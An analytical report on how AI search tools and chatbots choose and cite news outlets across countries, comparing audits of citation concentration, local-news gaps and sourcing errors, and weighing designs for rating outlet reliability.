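| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different news outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
| Share of news citations going to the top 20 | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Most cited site | Reuters (22.8%) | indiatimes.com (4.3%) | BBC (3.2%) |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
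| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets, where rated | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Left-leaning outlets far outnumber right-leaning ones, which Yang calls a pronounced liberal bias, but between 73% and 85% of each company's citations went to outlets in the centre of the political scale. The scale also works badly outside the United States because it depends on which American voters share an outlet's links. It places RBC and the Chinese portal Sina on the left, and Sina's rival Sohu in the centre.

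The quality ratings have a similar problem. They give a single low-quality label to indiatimes.com, Google's most cited news site, which hosts *The Times of India* and *The Economic Times*, two of India's best-known English-language papers, along with much lighter material. When users in India asked questions in English, the share of news citations going to low-quality outlets was 9.8 percentage points higher than for users in the United States, after Yang controlled for topic and model. Indian users may be getting worse sources, or the single label for indiatimes.com may be lowering the scores of ordinary Indian newspapers.

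Three Chinese portals, 163.com, Sohu and Sina, together supplied 5.5% of Perplexity's news citations, more than the BBC. China restricts what such portals may republish, so a link to Sohu can lead to a party paper's article without naming the paper.

In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the politics nor the quality of the cited outlets had a measurable effect on which answer users chose. Users chose longer answers more often. These preferences gave the companies little reason to change which outlets their systems cite.

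### Local news for local readers

*Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful audit of a single region. The researchers wrote a question about each of 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Venezuela, El Salvador and Haiti. They sent the questions to Google, Bing and Yahoo and to four LLMs with web search: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 3 and Perplexity's Sonar. Newer models have since replaced these LLMs.

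Kerche and colleagues varied the user's language and location separately:

| User | Location | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The event's country | Local |
| Tourist | The event's country | English |
| Diaspora | United States | Local |
| Foreigner | United States | English |

For local users, 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The LLMs' share was lower by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 (Perplexity), or roughly 30–38%. Google returned the least domestic news of the three search engines, and GPT-4o mini's shortfall was no longer significant when compared with Google alone. For other kinds of user, results varied by model. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where domestic outlets averaged more than half of the sources in every system.

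The researchers also measured whether a system keeps returning to the same outlets. Take two answers at random, then one outlet at random from each. The chance that the two outlets are the same is the collision probability, *C*. For a pair of answers citing sets of outlets *S*₁ and *S*₂, it is the number of outlets they share divided by the product of the two sets' sizes:

*C* = |*S*₁ ∩ *S*₂| / (|*S*₁| × |*S*₂|)

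If one answer cites two outlets, another cites four, and they have one in common, *C* is 1/(2 × 4) = 1/8. The effective number of outlets is 1/*C*, with *C* averaged over all pairs of answers. For this pair alone, it would be eight. A system that drew evenly on 100 outlets would score 100, however many links each answer had.

For English questions about events within a country, every LLM drew on a narrower range of outlets than the search engines did. For questions in Spanish, Portuguese or French, the results were mixed. Grok drew on a wider range than the search engines, so LLM search doesn't always narrow the choice of sources. Google already gave local users a narrower range than English speakers in the United States, with 76.5 effective outlets across the region compared with 124.

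Some choices in the study's method make these figures harder to interpret. For GPT-4o mini, the researchers could see only the links in the answer, while for the other systems they counted every page retrieved. Of the 1,901 events, 771 involved several countries, and such events tend to attract foreign coverage. In Haiti, the study treated French as the local language, although almost everyone there speaks Haitian Creole and far fewer speak French.

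The pattern also appears in Australia, a rich English-speaking country, where language can't be the cause. According to snurb.info, a media researcher's blog, Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney collected Copilot's news summaries twice a day for 30 days on computers in Sydney, using questions that Copilot suggests. About a fifth of the answers linked to Australian media, according to the university's *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows*. The university's *How AI is reshaping Australian news* reports that Copilot also gave prominence to MSN, the news portal of its owner, Microsoft. Some foreign sources were to be expected, because the suggested questions were about the day's news and not specifically about Australia.

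### Links that do not support the answer

A link to a local outlet helps the reader only if the outlet published what the answer attributes to it. In the Taiwan audit, almost 40% of Copilot's citations of professional news media contained a factual error, credited the wrong source, or both.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project with the BBC, is the broadest test of this problem. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

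They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems affected 31%, inaccuracy 20% and missing context 14%, and some answers had more than one of these problems. An accurate answer without a usable link also counted, so the 45% is not a rate of false answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. All four companies have updated their products since.

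Limiting AI search to reliable outlets would not prevent every error. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted one of the broadcaster's comedy segments as if it were news, and its link led to a video from *The Telegraph*. When Perplexity was asked the same question for the Georgian broadcaster GPB, it found nothing on GPB's site and wrongly concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not given one.

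The test can't show which outlets the assistants cite by default, because each question asked them to use the participating broadcaster's material where possible. The broadcasters also graded answers about their own journalism and are campaigning for more control over its use. However, they published detailed examples, so others can check their judgement.

### Where evidence is missing

The 18 countries in the EBU test are all in Europe, the Caucasus or North America. Latin America now has a detailed audit. For Africa, the Arab world and South and Southeast Asia, the evidence is indirect:

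- **Africa and the Arab world:** Suzgun and colleagues used the BBC's French service for Africa and its Arabic service, but each serves many countries. A high score in Arabic doesn't show whether an Egyptian reader gets Egyptian outlets.
- **South Asia:** There are the Hindi results and Yang's figures for users in India, but no comparable test of news in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal or Sri Lanka.
- **Southeast Asia:** The comparison of English and local-language questions in Singapore and Malaysia concerned health.

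Yang reports that Jaidka and Furniturewala connected an OpenAI model to a news API and tested it with more than 80,000 queries across 11 countries with elections. The tool returned less relevant and lower-quality material than Google News, but this is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini because the researchers built the tool themselves.

None of these audits tested a commercial chatbot with news questions sent from inside an African or Arab country. Suzgun and colleagues sent all their questions from servers in the United States and warn that this may have increased the share of English sources in Hindi answers.

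In Arabic, GPT-4o mini relied on Al Jazeera, and most of its other citations went to RT's Arabic site and two Egyptian papers, *Al-Masry Al-Youm* and *Youm7*. *NewsBench* (2026), a scoring method for AI news answers, deducts points for citing Al Jazeera, which it classes as state-controlled, but not for citing the BBC. A chatbot tuned to this score would cite Al Jazeera less. A proper audit would be useful because nobody has measured which outlets would replace it.

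### Why local outlets may be missing

The search index may lack pages from domestic outlets. In Latin America, the share of domestic news generally rose with the number of web addresses registered under a country's own ending, such as .br for Brazil. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 38.8% of errors to searches that found too little relevant material, often on village-level incidents or minor officials. Both findings are consistent with missing pages, but the same failures would occur if the index held the right pages and the search engine ranked them too low.

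The search engine may rank some outlets low. In another 32.7% of errors, the chatbot had found a page on the right subject but with different details. In Peru, Google's share of domestic news differed from the other search engines' by more than 20 percentage points before any LLM had read a page. An LLM that relies on one of these engines starts with the same gaps in its sources.

The language of the query separately affects which outlets AI search cites, because a chatbot may turn a Hindi question into an English search. The health comparison gives the clearest evidence that language matters, since only the language changed.

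Some publishers have also blocked AI companies through robots.txt, a file in which a site asks crawlers to stay away (Zhao and Berman, 2025, *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*). None of Sweden's large commercial news outlets appeared in Copilot's Swedish answers about Taiwan, although they had covered the election. Copilot used Swedish Wikipedia, foreign think tanks and American policy organisations instead. The researchers who studied these answers attribute the outlets' absence to their decision to opt out.

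The BBC asks AI crawlers to keep out, but the effect depends on the company. Suzgun and colleagues drew every question from a BBC article, yet Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. These differences may reflect which companies comply with the BBC's request rather than how well their systems search. In a British test by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, the BBC still supplied 41% of the news links in Google's AI summaries and 31% of Perplexity's, Press Gazette reports.

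Licensing deals could explain part of OpenAI's concentration. When it launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, the company named Reuters, the Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, *Time*, *El País*, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde* among its publishing partners. All seven are among the ten news sites that OpenAI's models cited most in Yang's data, and together they received 50.7% of those models' news citations. Reuters received 1.5% of the news citations from Perplexity's models. But OpenAI may have sought deals with the outlets its system already favoured, and *The Wall Street Journal* is not in the top 20 even though its owner was also a partner.

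The last possible explanation is that the model already prefers certain outlets. Experiments that swapped outlets' names on identical stories have shown that LLMs favour some names, but no audit of a working product has measured how much this affects its links. The Georgian case suggests that prompting may not overcome such a preference. GPB reported that few assistants consistently used its site even when the prompt told them to, and that most answers defaulted to English-language summaries. The EBU had asked broadcasters to lift their crawler blocks for the test, so a block is an unlikely explanation unless the crawlers had not yet registered the change.

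### How to separate the causes

A researcher could distinguish these causes by following a known set of articles through the system, but not by counting the final links. Suppose, using invented figures, that Norland's papers published 100 articles about Sunday's election, foreign outlets published another 100, and the researcher could see what happened to all 200.

| Stage | Norland's articles | Foreign articles |
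|---|---|---|
| Published | 100 | 100 |
| In the index | 60 | 90 |
| Passed to the LLM | 24 | 54 |
| Cited in answers | 12 | 27 |

Foreign articles get 2.25 times as many citations as local ones. They are 1.5 times as likely to be in the index (90 against 60) and, once indexed, 1.5 times as likely to reach the LLM (60% against 40%). The LLM then cites half of the articles it receives from each group. The whole gap comes from the two earlier stages (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25), so retraining the model to favour local papers would not address the cause.

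Within each stage, the researcher can change one thing at a time:

- To explain a missing page, check whether the publisher's robots.txt blocks the crawler.
- To separate language from location, ask the same question in two languages from two places, as Kerche and colleagues did.
- To measure a block or a licensing deal, compare an outlet's citations before and after the date it began with those of similar outlets that changed nothing.
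- To measure the model prior, give the LLM a fixed set of articles and swap the outlets' names.

Outsiders can run the language test cheaply, but the counts by stage require the companies' records. OpenAI's interface gave Kerche and colleagues only the links in the answer. Suzgun and colleagues received Gemini's links as redirect addresses that hid the destination. Because the EU classes ChatGPT as a very large search engine, approved researchers can ask OpenAI for the missing data.

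### Harms shown and harms inferred

The audits directly show harm to users who receive false statements attributed to respected outlets, and to the outlets blamed for them. They also show that the chatbots tested in February 2026 answered questions from Hindi news less accurately than questions from the other five services. For Latin America, they show that people who asked about their own country, from that country and in the local language, got a smaller share of domestic news from each of the four LLMs than from the average search engine.

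The researchers infer the effects on readers and outlets. Kerche and colleagues did not check whether answers with fewer domestic sources were worse, and none of these audits followed readers to see what they learned. The researchers cite studies linking the decline of local news to lower political knowledge and participation, but losing a town's newspaper is a much larger change than losing a few links. Outlets could plausibly also lose visits and advertising income, since readers can't click on links that never appear. Measuring that loss would require comparing outlets' own traffic records across countries where chatbots cite them more and less.

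Citing more domestic outlets would not always help. In Venezuela, where the government has closed or pressured much of the critical press, a higher domestic share could mean more official news. The measure could also misclassify outlets that have moved abroad. *El Faro*, an investigative site founded in El Salvador, moved its legal base to Costa Rica in 2023 to escape government pressure. A count based on where outlets are registered could treat it as foreign, and so score an answer citing a government paper as more local than one citing *El Faro*.

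## One standard for every country or a standard for each

An AI company that decided to cite more local newsrooms would still need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. It could hold every outlet to the same criteria, or adapt the criteria to each media system.

### The argument for one standard

The universal argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a report is accurate does not depend on the country it comes from.
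2. Criteria such as open corrections and named owners track accuracy.
3. So the same criteria should apply everywhere.

In its FAQ, NewsGuard calls its nine criteria basic principles of reliable journalism and says it applies them equally to an established newspaper and a popular blogger. Its rating guide adds that there is no liberal or conservative way to correct errors openly.

One objection to the first premise is that accuracy depends on definitions, which vary, as with the conflicting figures for India's share of the world's merchant sailors. But if a reporter states the definition, the figure is equally right or wrong in Delhi and London. Words such as "coup" are harder because governments disagree about the definition, but an AI system can still report that soldiers detained the president and say who calls it a coup.

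The second premise is weaker. Half of NewsGuard's points reward habits other than accuracy, so a truthful weekly that hides its staff from the police could score 57.5. Defenders can reply that a criterion is useful if outlets that meet it are accurate more often than outlets that don't. Raters who use different criteria mostly agree about which sites are bad, so the criteria probably do track accuracy where people have compared ratings, mainly in the United States and Western Europe. But nobody has shown that they track it equally well in every country, which the conclusion requires.

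### The argument for local standards

The contextual argument starts from that gap:

1. The outward signs of an accurate outlet differ from one media system to another.
2. A rating should give each sign the weight it deserves as evidence in that country.
3. So the criteria should differ between countries.

Bylines are an example, with invented figures. In a country where reporters can safely sign their work, 90 of 100 accurate outlets name their authors, as do 40 of 100 inaccurate ones. Of the 70 outlets without bylines, only 10 are accurate, or 14%. In a country where the police arrest critical reporters, 20 of 100 accurate outlets name their authors, while 80 of 100 inaccurate ones do, because most of them support the government and do not fear arrest. There, 80 of the 100 outlets without bylines are accurate. Lowering an outlet's rating for missing bylines makes the ratings more accurate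 in the first country and less accurate in the second.

Journalists agree more than the first premise suggests. The Worlds of Journalism Study found strong support for checking facts in all 75 countries, and Italian journalists value detachment more than American ones do. An AI company that made allowances for Italian papers because it assumed they mix news with opinion might be relying on a stereotype from 2004. But shared values don't produce the same visible habits where police treat journalists differently. Editors in Stockholm and Asmara may both believe in signing articles, but the editor in Asmara can't safely do it.

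The more serious worry concerns the second premise, because local standards could excuse propaganda. Chinese journalists rate supporting the government higher than the average of their ratings for all journalistic roles. If the local standard were whatever local journalists expect of one another, *People's Daily* would meet it, and a government that jails dissenting reporters would be setting the standard for its own press.

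The reply is that this argument supports using local evidence to judge accuracy, but not setting a different goal for each country. Supporting party policy isn't a sign of accuracy anywhere, so it doesn't raise an outlet's rating, however many journalists approve of it. A site that withholds bylines for safety gets an allowance because missing names are weak evidence of dishonesty in its country, while a state agency that repeats a ministry's false claim gets no allowance.

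Local weights still pose a practical problem. To learn what missing bylines indicate in a country with a censored press, someone must already know which of its outlets are accurate, and censorship hides that too. Local weights would therefore be least certain in the countries where they differ most from the usual ones. A careful rater would make an allowance only for a documented danger, such as the imprisonment of reporters, and never for custom alone.

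### One accuracy test and separate facts

Both sides want accuracy in every country and disagree only about what counts as evidence of it. A middle position would be to measure accuracy directly, in the same way everywhere, and record other information about an outlet without scoring it.

To test accuracy, checkers would draw a random sample of an outlet's factual claims and compare each one with public records, independent reports and later events. They would sort the claims into right, wrong and impossible to check. The uncheckable claims matter because NewsGuard's rule on false claims favours outlets in countries where nobody can publish contrary evidence.

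| | Right | Wrong | Impossible to check | Possible share of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent daily | 88 | 4 | 8 | 4–12% |
| State daily | 50 | 2 | 48 | 2–50% |

If the checkers counted only proven falsehoods, the state daily would appear to make half as many false claims as its rival. Leaving out the claims they couldn't check would almost close the gap. The rates would be 3.8% (2 of 52) for the state daily and 4.3% (4 of 92) for its rival, but this assumes that unchecked claims are false at the same rate as checked ones. The range in the last column gives a better picture because it shows how little anyone knows about the state daily's accuracy.

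Beside this result, the record would hold four kinds of fact, each with a date and a source:

- **ownership:** who owns the outlet and who pays for it
- **control:** who appoints its editors, and any evidence that someone interferes in its coverage
- **partisanship:** which side it takes, in local terms
- **access:** whether its reporters can enter official briefings and work openly in the country they cover

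An AI system would use these facts only when they are relevant to the question. For example, the mayor's power to pick the editor of the imaginary *Harbour Daily* is essential to a story about port contracts but irrelevant to a court report.

Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* instead merges many rating lists into one number between 0 and 1. For example, it gives 0 to all 382 sites on a list that academics compiled to study disinformation during the 2016 American election. A single number makes outlets easy to rank, but a developer can't tell from it whether an outlet scored badly for inventing stories or for hiding its owner.

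The middle position has weaknesses too. An accuracy test can't detect what a paper leaves out, such as the port contracts in the *Harbour Daily*. The note about the mayor warns readers of possible gaps, but only a comparison with other papers would reveal them. True facts can also mislead, as Twitter's "government-funded" label for NPR did, so the record has to include how much of an outlet's funding comes from the state.

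### An allowlist and a label from one company

In June 2026 NewsGuard launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that answers only from about 12,000 sites the company rates as reliable (NewsGuard, 2026). The company has rated more than 36,000 sources in all, but these include podcasts, television and social media accounts, so the two figures don't show what share of news sites failed. The chatbot also checks its answers against NewsGuard's catalogue of 64,000 examples of false claims. It will cost $6 a month after a free period, and half the revenue from citations goes to the publishers it cites.

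NewsGuard excludes any source that promotes provably false claims, is operated by a hostile foreign adversary, or scores below 60. Without the rule on false claims, a well-presented site that regularly published falsehoods could still score high enough to be included. The rule on foreign adversaries would exclude *China Daily* no matter how high its score rose.

By adding these rules, NewsGuard has in effect accepted that its score alone is not enough. Although the company defends one standard for everybody, its second rule depends on who controls an outlet, not on its accuracy. The rule reduces control to a yes or no, and the answer depends on the reader's country, because people in Delhi or Hanoi might name different adversaries from people in New York.

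Besides news outlets, the list includes credible sites run by local governments, hospitals and universities, so it need not leave out official election results. Some publishers have made much narrower allowlists. Rai, the chatbot of the Philippine news site Rappler, and Ask FT, a tool for the *Financial Times*' professional subscribers, answer only from their own publications, according to GIJN, so their users at least know whose account they are getting.

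The other product, NewsGuard's browser extension, rates sources without removing any. Since 12 May 2026, it has shown subscribers NewsGuard's scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. NewsGuard (2026) gives the example of an answer about Ukrainian border crossings in which ChatGPT cited TASS, the Russian state agency. The extension showed a score of 15 out of 100 next to the link and advised readers to "proceed with maximum caution".

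TASS's score of 15 means it failed NewsGuard's two largest criteria, since each is worth more than 15 points. *China Daily* passed the criterion on false content. TASS may publish more falsehoods, but its falsehoods may also be easier to catch, because Ukrainian and foreign reporters can check its claims about the war, while few outsiders can check what *China Daily* writes about Xinjiang.

A label leaves the reader free to judge, but the LLM finishes the answer before the score appears, so TASS's account has already shaped the text. Readers without a subscription see the link with no warning.

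### Four other designs

A developer can let the LLM decide what counts as news. This works better than many people expected. Chatbots corrected about three-quarters of the false stories in NPR's test, and separate audits of some of the same models by NewsGuard and by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found similar failure rates. This approach works badly when a site disguises what it is. In NewsGuard's test of partisan sites that pose as local news, 80 of the 81 answers that cited one didn't mention its politics.

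*What AI actually looks at when judging a news publisher* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) suggests a reason. Wilson-Beales put 201 questions about publishers to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI Mode and collected 4,003 answers with 20,016 citations. The answers cited no About page for 76% of publishers. Answers to questions about trust drew mostly on the publishers' journalism and on pages about standards and accountability. Chatbots may read pages they do not cite, but one that looks mainly at articles could easily miss a disclosure in small type.

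With a national register, the state or a body it recognises would decide which outlets count as news. The advantage is that somebody has checked each outlet's name and address. Article 18 declarations, in which European outlets vouch for themselves, and Naver's partnerships in South Korea are milder versions.

Some ratings already use local experts. State Media Monitor relies on local journalists and experts to judge whether editors are free. The Global Disinformation Index commissioned Pratelli and Petrocchi to rate Italian outlets, and NewsGuard has a senior adviser in each of several countries, including one who spent 30 years at the Italian news agency ANSA. NewsGuard and the Index use local people to apply the same criteria everywhere. A local panel could contribute more by also writing the notes on control and partisanship.

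The last design judges articles instead of outlets. Microsoft, which shows NewsGuard's ratings in a search tool for schools, warns teachers that the ratings cover entire sites, so *The Seattle Times* has a perfect score although it also prints opinion pieces. Rating each article would avoid this problem, and LLMs make it affordable. In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025) had 27 editors from European public broadcasters and eight LLMs rate the same 30 articles, translated into English, for depth, diversity, relevance across borders and a constructive outlook. They call the match between the LLMs' ratings and the editors' promising.

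The editors' ratings of a single article typically spanned about two points on a five-point scale, so the LLMs were matching an average of people who disagreed. The four qualities don't include accuracy, and a false article can be deep and diverse. Mel and Noir cite earlier work in which LLMs' reliability ratings of single articles overlapped substantially with experts', especially in spotting sensational language. That is the easy part of judging reliability, and it doesn't catch careful liars, who avoid such language.

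### Five cases

The table applies each design to five publishers. One is an invented site that exiled Eritreans run from Stockholm. Its reporting is accurate, and it has no bylines because its contributors have relatives in Eritrea. The others are Eritrea's state broadcaster, the only broadcaster in the country; *Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's paper; *Shukan Bunshun*, a weekly outside Japan's press clubs; and the *Alaska Navigator*, a local news site that a Republican group runs. Nobody has run this comparison, so the entries are predictions based on each design's rules and the tests of chatbots.

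| Design | Exile site | Eritrean state broadcaster | *Akahata* | *Shukan Bunshun* | *Alaska Navigator* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard's allowlist | Could score 95, but out if unrated | Out | Out if unrated | Out if unrated | Out |
| Label beside the citation | Blank if unrated | Blank if unrated | Blank if unrated | Blank if unrated | Warning if rated |
| LLM's own judgement | Knows little about it | Probably distrusts it | Knows the party, may mark it down | May treat it as gossip | Probably takes it for local news |
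| National register | Out | In | No register | No register | No register |
| Local expert panel | In, if the panel can speak freely | In, with control stated | In, with the party named | In, unless the big papers pick the panel | Probably exposed |
| Judging articles | In when others confirm the story | In for routine news, doubtful on politics | In when the facts are right | Scoops doubtful until others confirm them | In when the facts are right |

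The allowlist deals correctly with the American site but probably excludes three useful sources, mainly because NewsGuard covers only nine countries, and Sweden and Japan are not among them. Nearly all of the exiles' shortcomings would be acceptable under NewsGuard's criteria. The register does worst, because the only publisher it admits is the broadcaster of a government that has held journalists without trial since 2001.

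The table also makes the *Navigator*'s result look more certain than it is. If all its stories were true but it hid its backer, it could lose 18 points for undisclosed one-sided coverage, 12.5 for an undisclosed viewpoint and 7.5 for burying its owner's name, and still pass with 62. Losing another 5 points, for instance for an editor's undeclared conflict of interest, would bring it down to 57, a failing score. NewsGuard says its chatbot excludes secretly funded local sites, but the three published rules would not guarantee that.

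Article checks and local panels have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them. Checking the *Navigator*'s fentanyl story against the record would show that it flattered the senator, but not who paid for it. A panel in Alaska could find out who paid, but could not read every story. The exile site needs both, because a panel can explain the missing names and article checks can show whether its reports are accurate.

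When nobody has rated an outlet, the developer's default matters more than any of these designs. An allowlist excludes the outlet as if it had been rejected. A system could instead use the outlet's articles, attribute their claims, and tell the reader that nobody has assessed the source.

### What developers publish about their rules

The three largest developers of chatbots publish much less than NewsGuard about how they choose sources. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), its public guide to how its models should behave, calls for "evidence-based information from reliable sources" on factual questions. On disputed topics, it gives particular weight to views that reliable sources support. The passage does not define "reliable". OpenAI has since reorganised the guide.

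OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" meant to help people find relevant, reliable information, but does not name them. To be eligible, a site must let OpenAI's search crawler in, but OpenAI does not guarantee any site a place. ChatGPT may also send rewritten questions to other companies' search engines, whose ranking rules then affect the answer.

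Even regular users would struggle to infer the rules from the results. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* reports that Chris Green ran 1,000 prompts through ChatGPT up to ten times each. Across 9,946 completed searches, he found internal labels for several retrieval systems, one of which was the primary source in 88.1% of cases. The cited sources changed when ChatGPT switched systems, but the citations did not show the switch. An outlet could therefore disappear from the answers even if nobody had lowered its rating.

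Anthropic publishes the core of Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's question. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude about a rule missing from the published text, Claude described other instructions that Anthropic has not published, including guidelines for web search and citation. Models can make mistakes when describing their own instructions, but Willison concluded that crucial parts of the prompt remain private.

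Google's most concrete published rules concern labels. Its *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*, from May 2026, announces a "Highly Cited" badge for articles that many other stories cite. The badge could send readers to *Shukan Bunshun* after newspapers followed up a scandal it had reported. If only one paper in a captured press reported a minister's bribes, the badge would not help it, because no other paper would cite the story.

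An editor in Dhaka could not learn from any of these documents why ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini ignores her paper. A useful rule would state how the system treats outlets it has no information about, which ratings the company licenses and for which countries, and where an outlet can complain. Companies have a fair reason to keep exact ranking weights secret, because spammers would exploit them, but that reason applies much less to a policy on unknown outlets or a list of licensed ratings.

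### Gaming, pressure and cost

Publishers adapt to any rule that brings them readers or money, and many sites have already adapted to NewsGuard's ratings. If sites are paid for being on an allowlist, one with 57.5 points has an even stronger motive to move its owner's name to a more visible page, which would raise its score to 65.

Other designs can be gamed in other ways. NewsGuard describes a Russian operation that published 6.3 million articles in 2025 to spread 207 false claims, about 30,000 per claim, so that search tools would find them. Counting how many sites agree rewards this tactic. Judging articles by their tone rewards neutral wording, which any LLM can produce. A random accuracy test is harder to game, though an outlet could pad its pages with football scores and weather. Checkers can guard against this by drawing most of the sample from subjects that affect the interests of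 the outlet's owner or party.

Governments can pressure whoever keeps the list. The FTC has announced a proposed order against another advertising group, Havas, on terms similar to those for Omnicom and the others. The FTC alleges collusion that deprived outlets with "disfavored political viewpoints" of advertising. Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* notes that the Omnicom order restricts "exclusion lists" of publishers, and argues that its main purpose is to intimidate agencies. NewsGuard's Gordon Crovitz blames lobbying by Newsmax, which has a much lower score than its rival Fox News, according to MediaPost's *FTC*.

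These orders bind advertising agencies, not AI companies, but they show that a government can hurt a rating company through its customers without interfering with the ratings. A developer that bought all its judgements from one company would share that risk. Using several sources and publishing dated facts would reduce it, because a statement such as "the ministry appoints the editor" is either true or false, while an official can dispute the word "unreliable" indefinitely. Local panels face a cruder threat, since their members may go to prison for an honest answer. Panels for closed countries would have to sit abroad or keep their members' names secret. If the names were secret, readers could not check for conflicts of interest, a problem that applicants to Naver have already met.

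Money limits all of this. NewsGuard has hired about 50 journalists and aims to review every site at least once a year. If it covered 35,000 sources, each journalist would have to review 700 a year, or about three every working day, which leaves little time to sample claims. If checking one claim took half an hour, checking 100 claims from one outlet would take 50 hours. Fifty people working 1,750 hours a year could then test 1,750 outlets, or one in twenty.

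The workload looks more manageable for the countries that rating companies neglect. Checking a country with a state broadcaster, two party papers and one independent site would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. India or Nigeria would take far longer, but checkers there could begin with the outlets that AI search already cites and let an LLM do the first pass. NewsGuard uses AI for copy editing and translation but leaves every judgement about its criteria to people.

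### Who should choose

States have the weakest claim to choose the sources. They can fairly ban an outlet by a published law that courts can review, as the EU did with RT, and a chatbot must obey such a law where it applies. A general list of approved outlets is harder to justify, because the government that writes it is also the subject of the reporting.

Publishers already influence what AI systems treat as news by blocking their crawlers. In Editor and Publisher's *Your AI blocking rules are making editorial decisions*, Sam Michelson discusses his consultancy's study of 44 news sites and eight AI engines. He argues that blocks don't always have the effect publishers expect and can affect which other sources fill the gap. An editor who blocks crawlers to protect her paper's income may leave AI systems to rely on a ministry's website instead. She should be free to do so, but the newsroom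 should be involved in the decision along with the legal department.

Google lets people mark any site that publishes fresh content as a preferred source, and its AI answers label links to that site. By May 2026 people had selected more than 345,000 different sources, and Google says they are twice as likely to click on a source they have chosen. A reader in Athens can choose her usual paper without Google having to define what counts as journalism in Greece. But being chosen doesn't show that a source is accurate, because One Nation can ask its supporters to choose the *Alaska Navigator*. Many users also ask chatbots whether a source is reliable.

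The developer still has to choose the default, which is what most people will see. Even a developer that claims not to choose sets one through its index, ranking and training data. It can share the work by asking people who know each country to supply the facts, letting readers add sources, and letting publishers contest their entries in the record. If the *Harbour Daily* got a new owner, its editor could send in the deed of sale and have the entry changed within days, but she has no way to correct assumptions a model learned in training.
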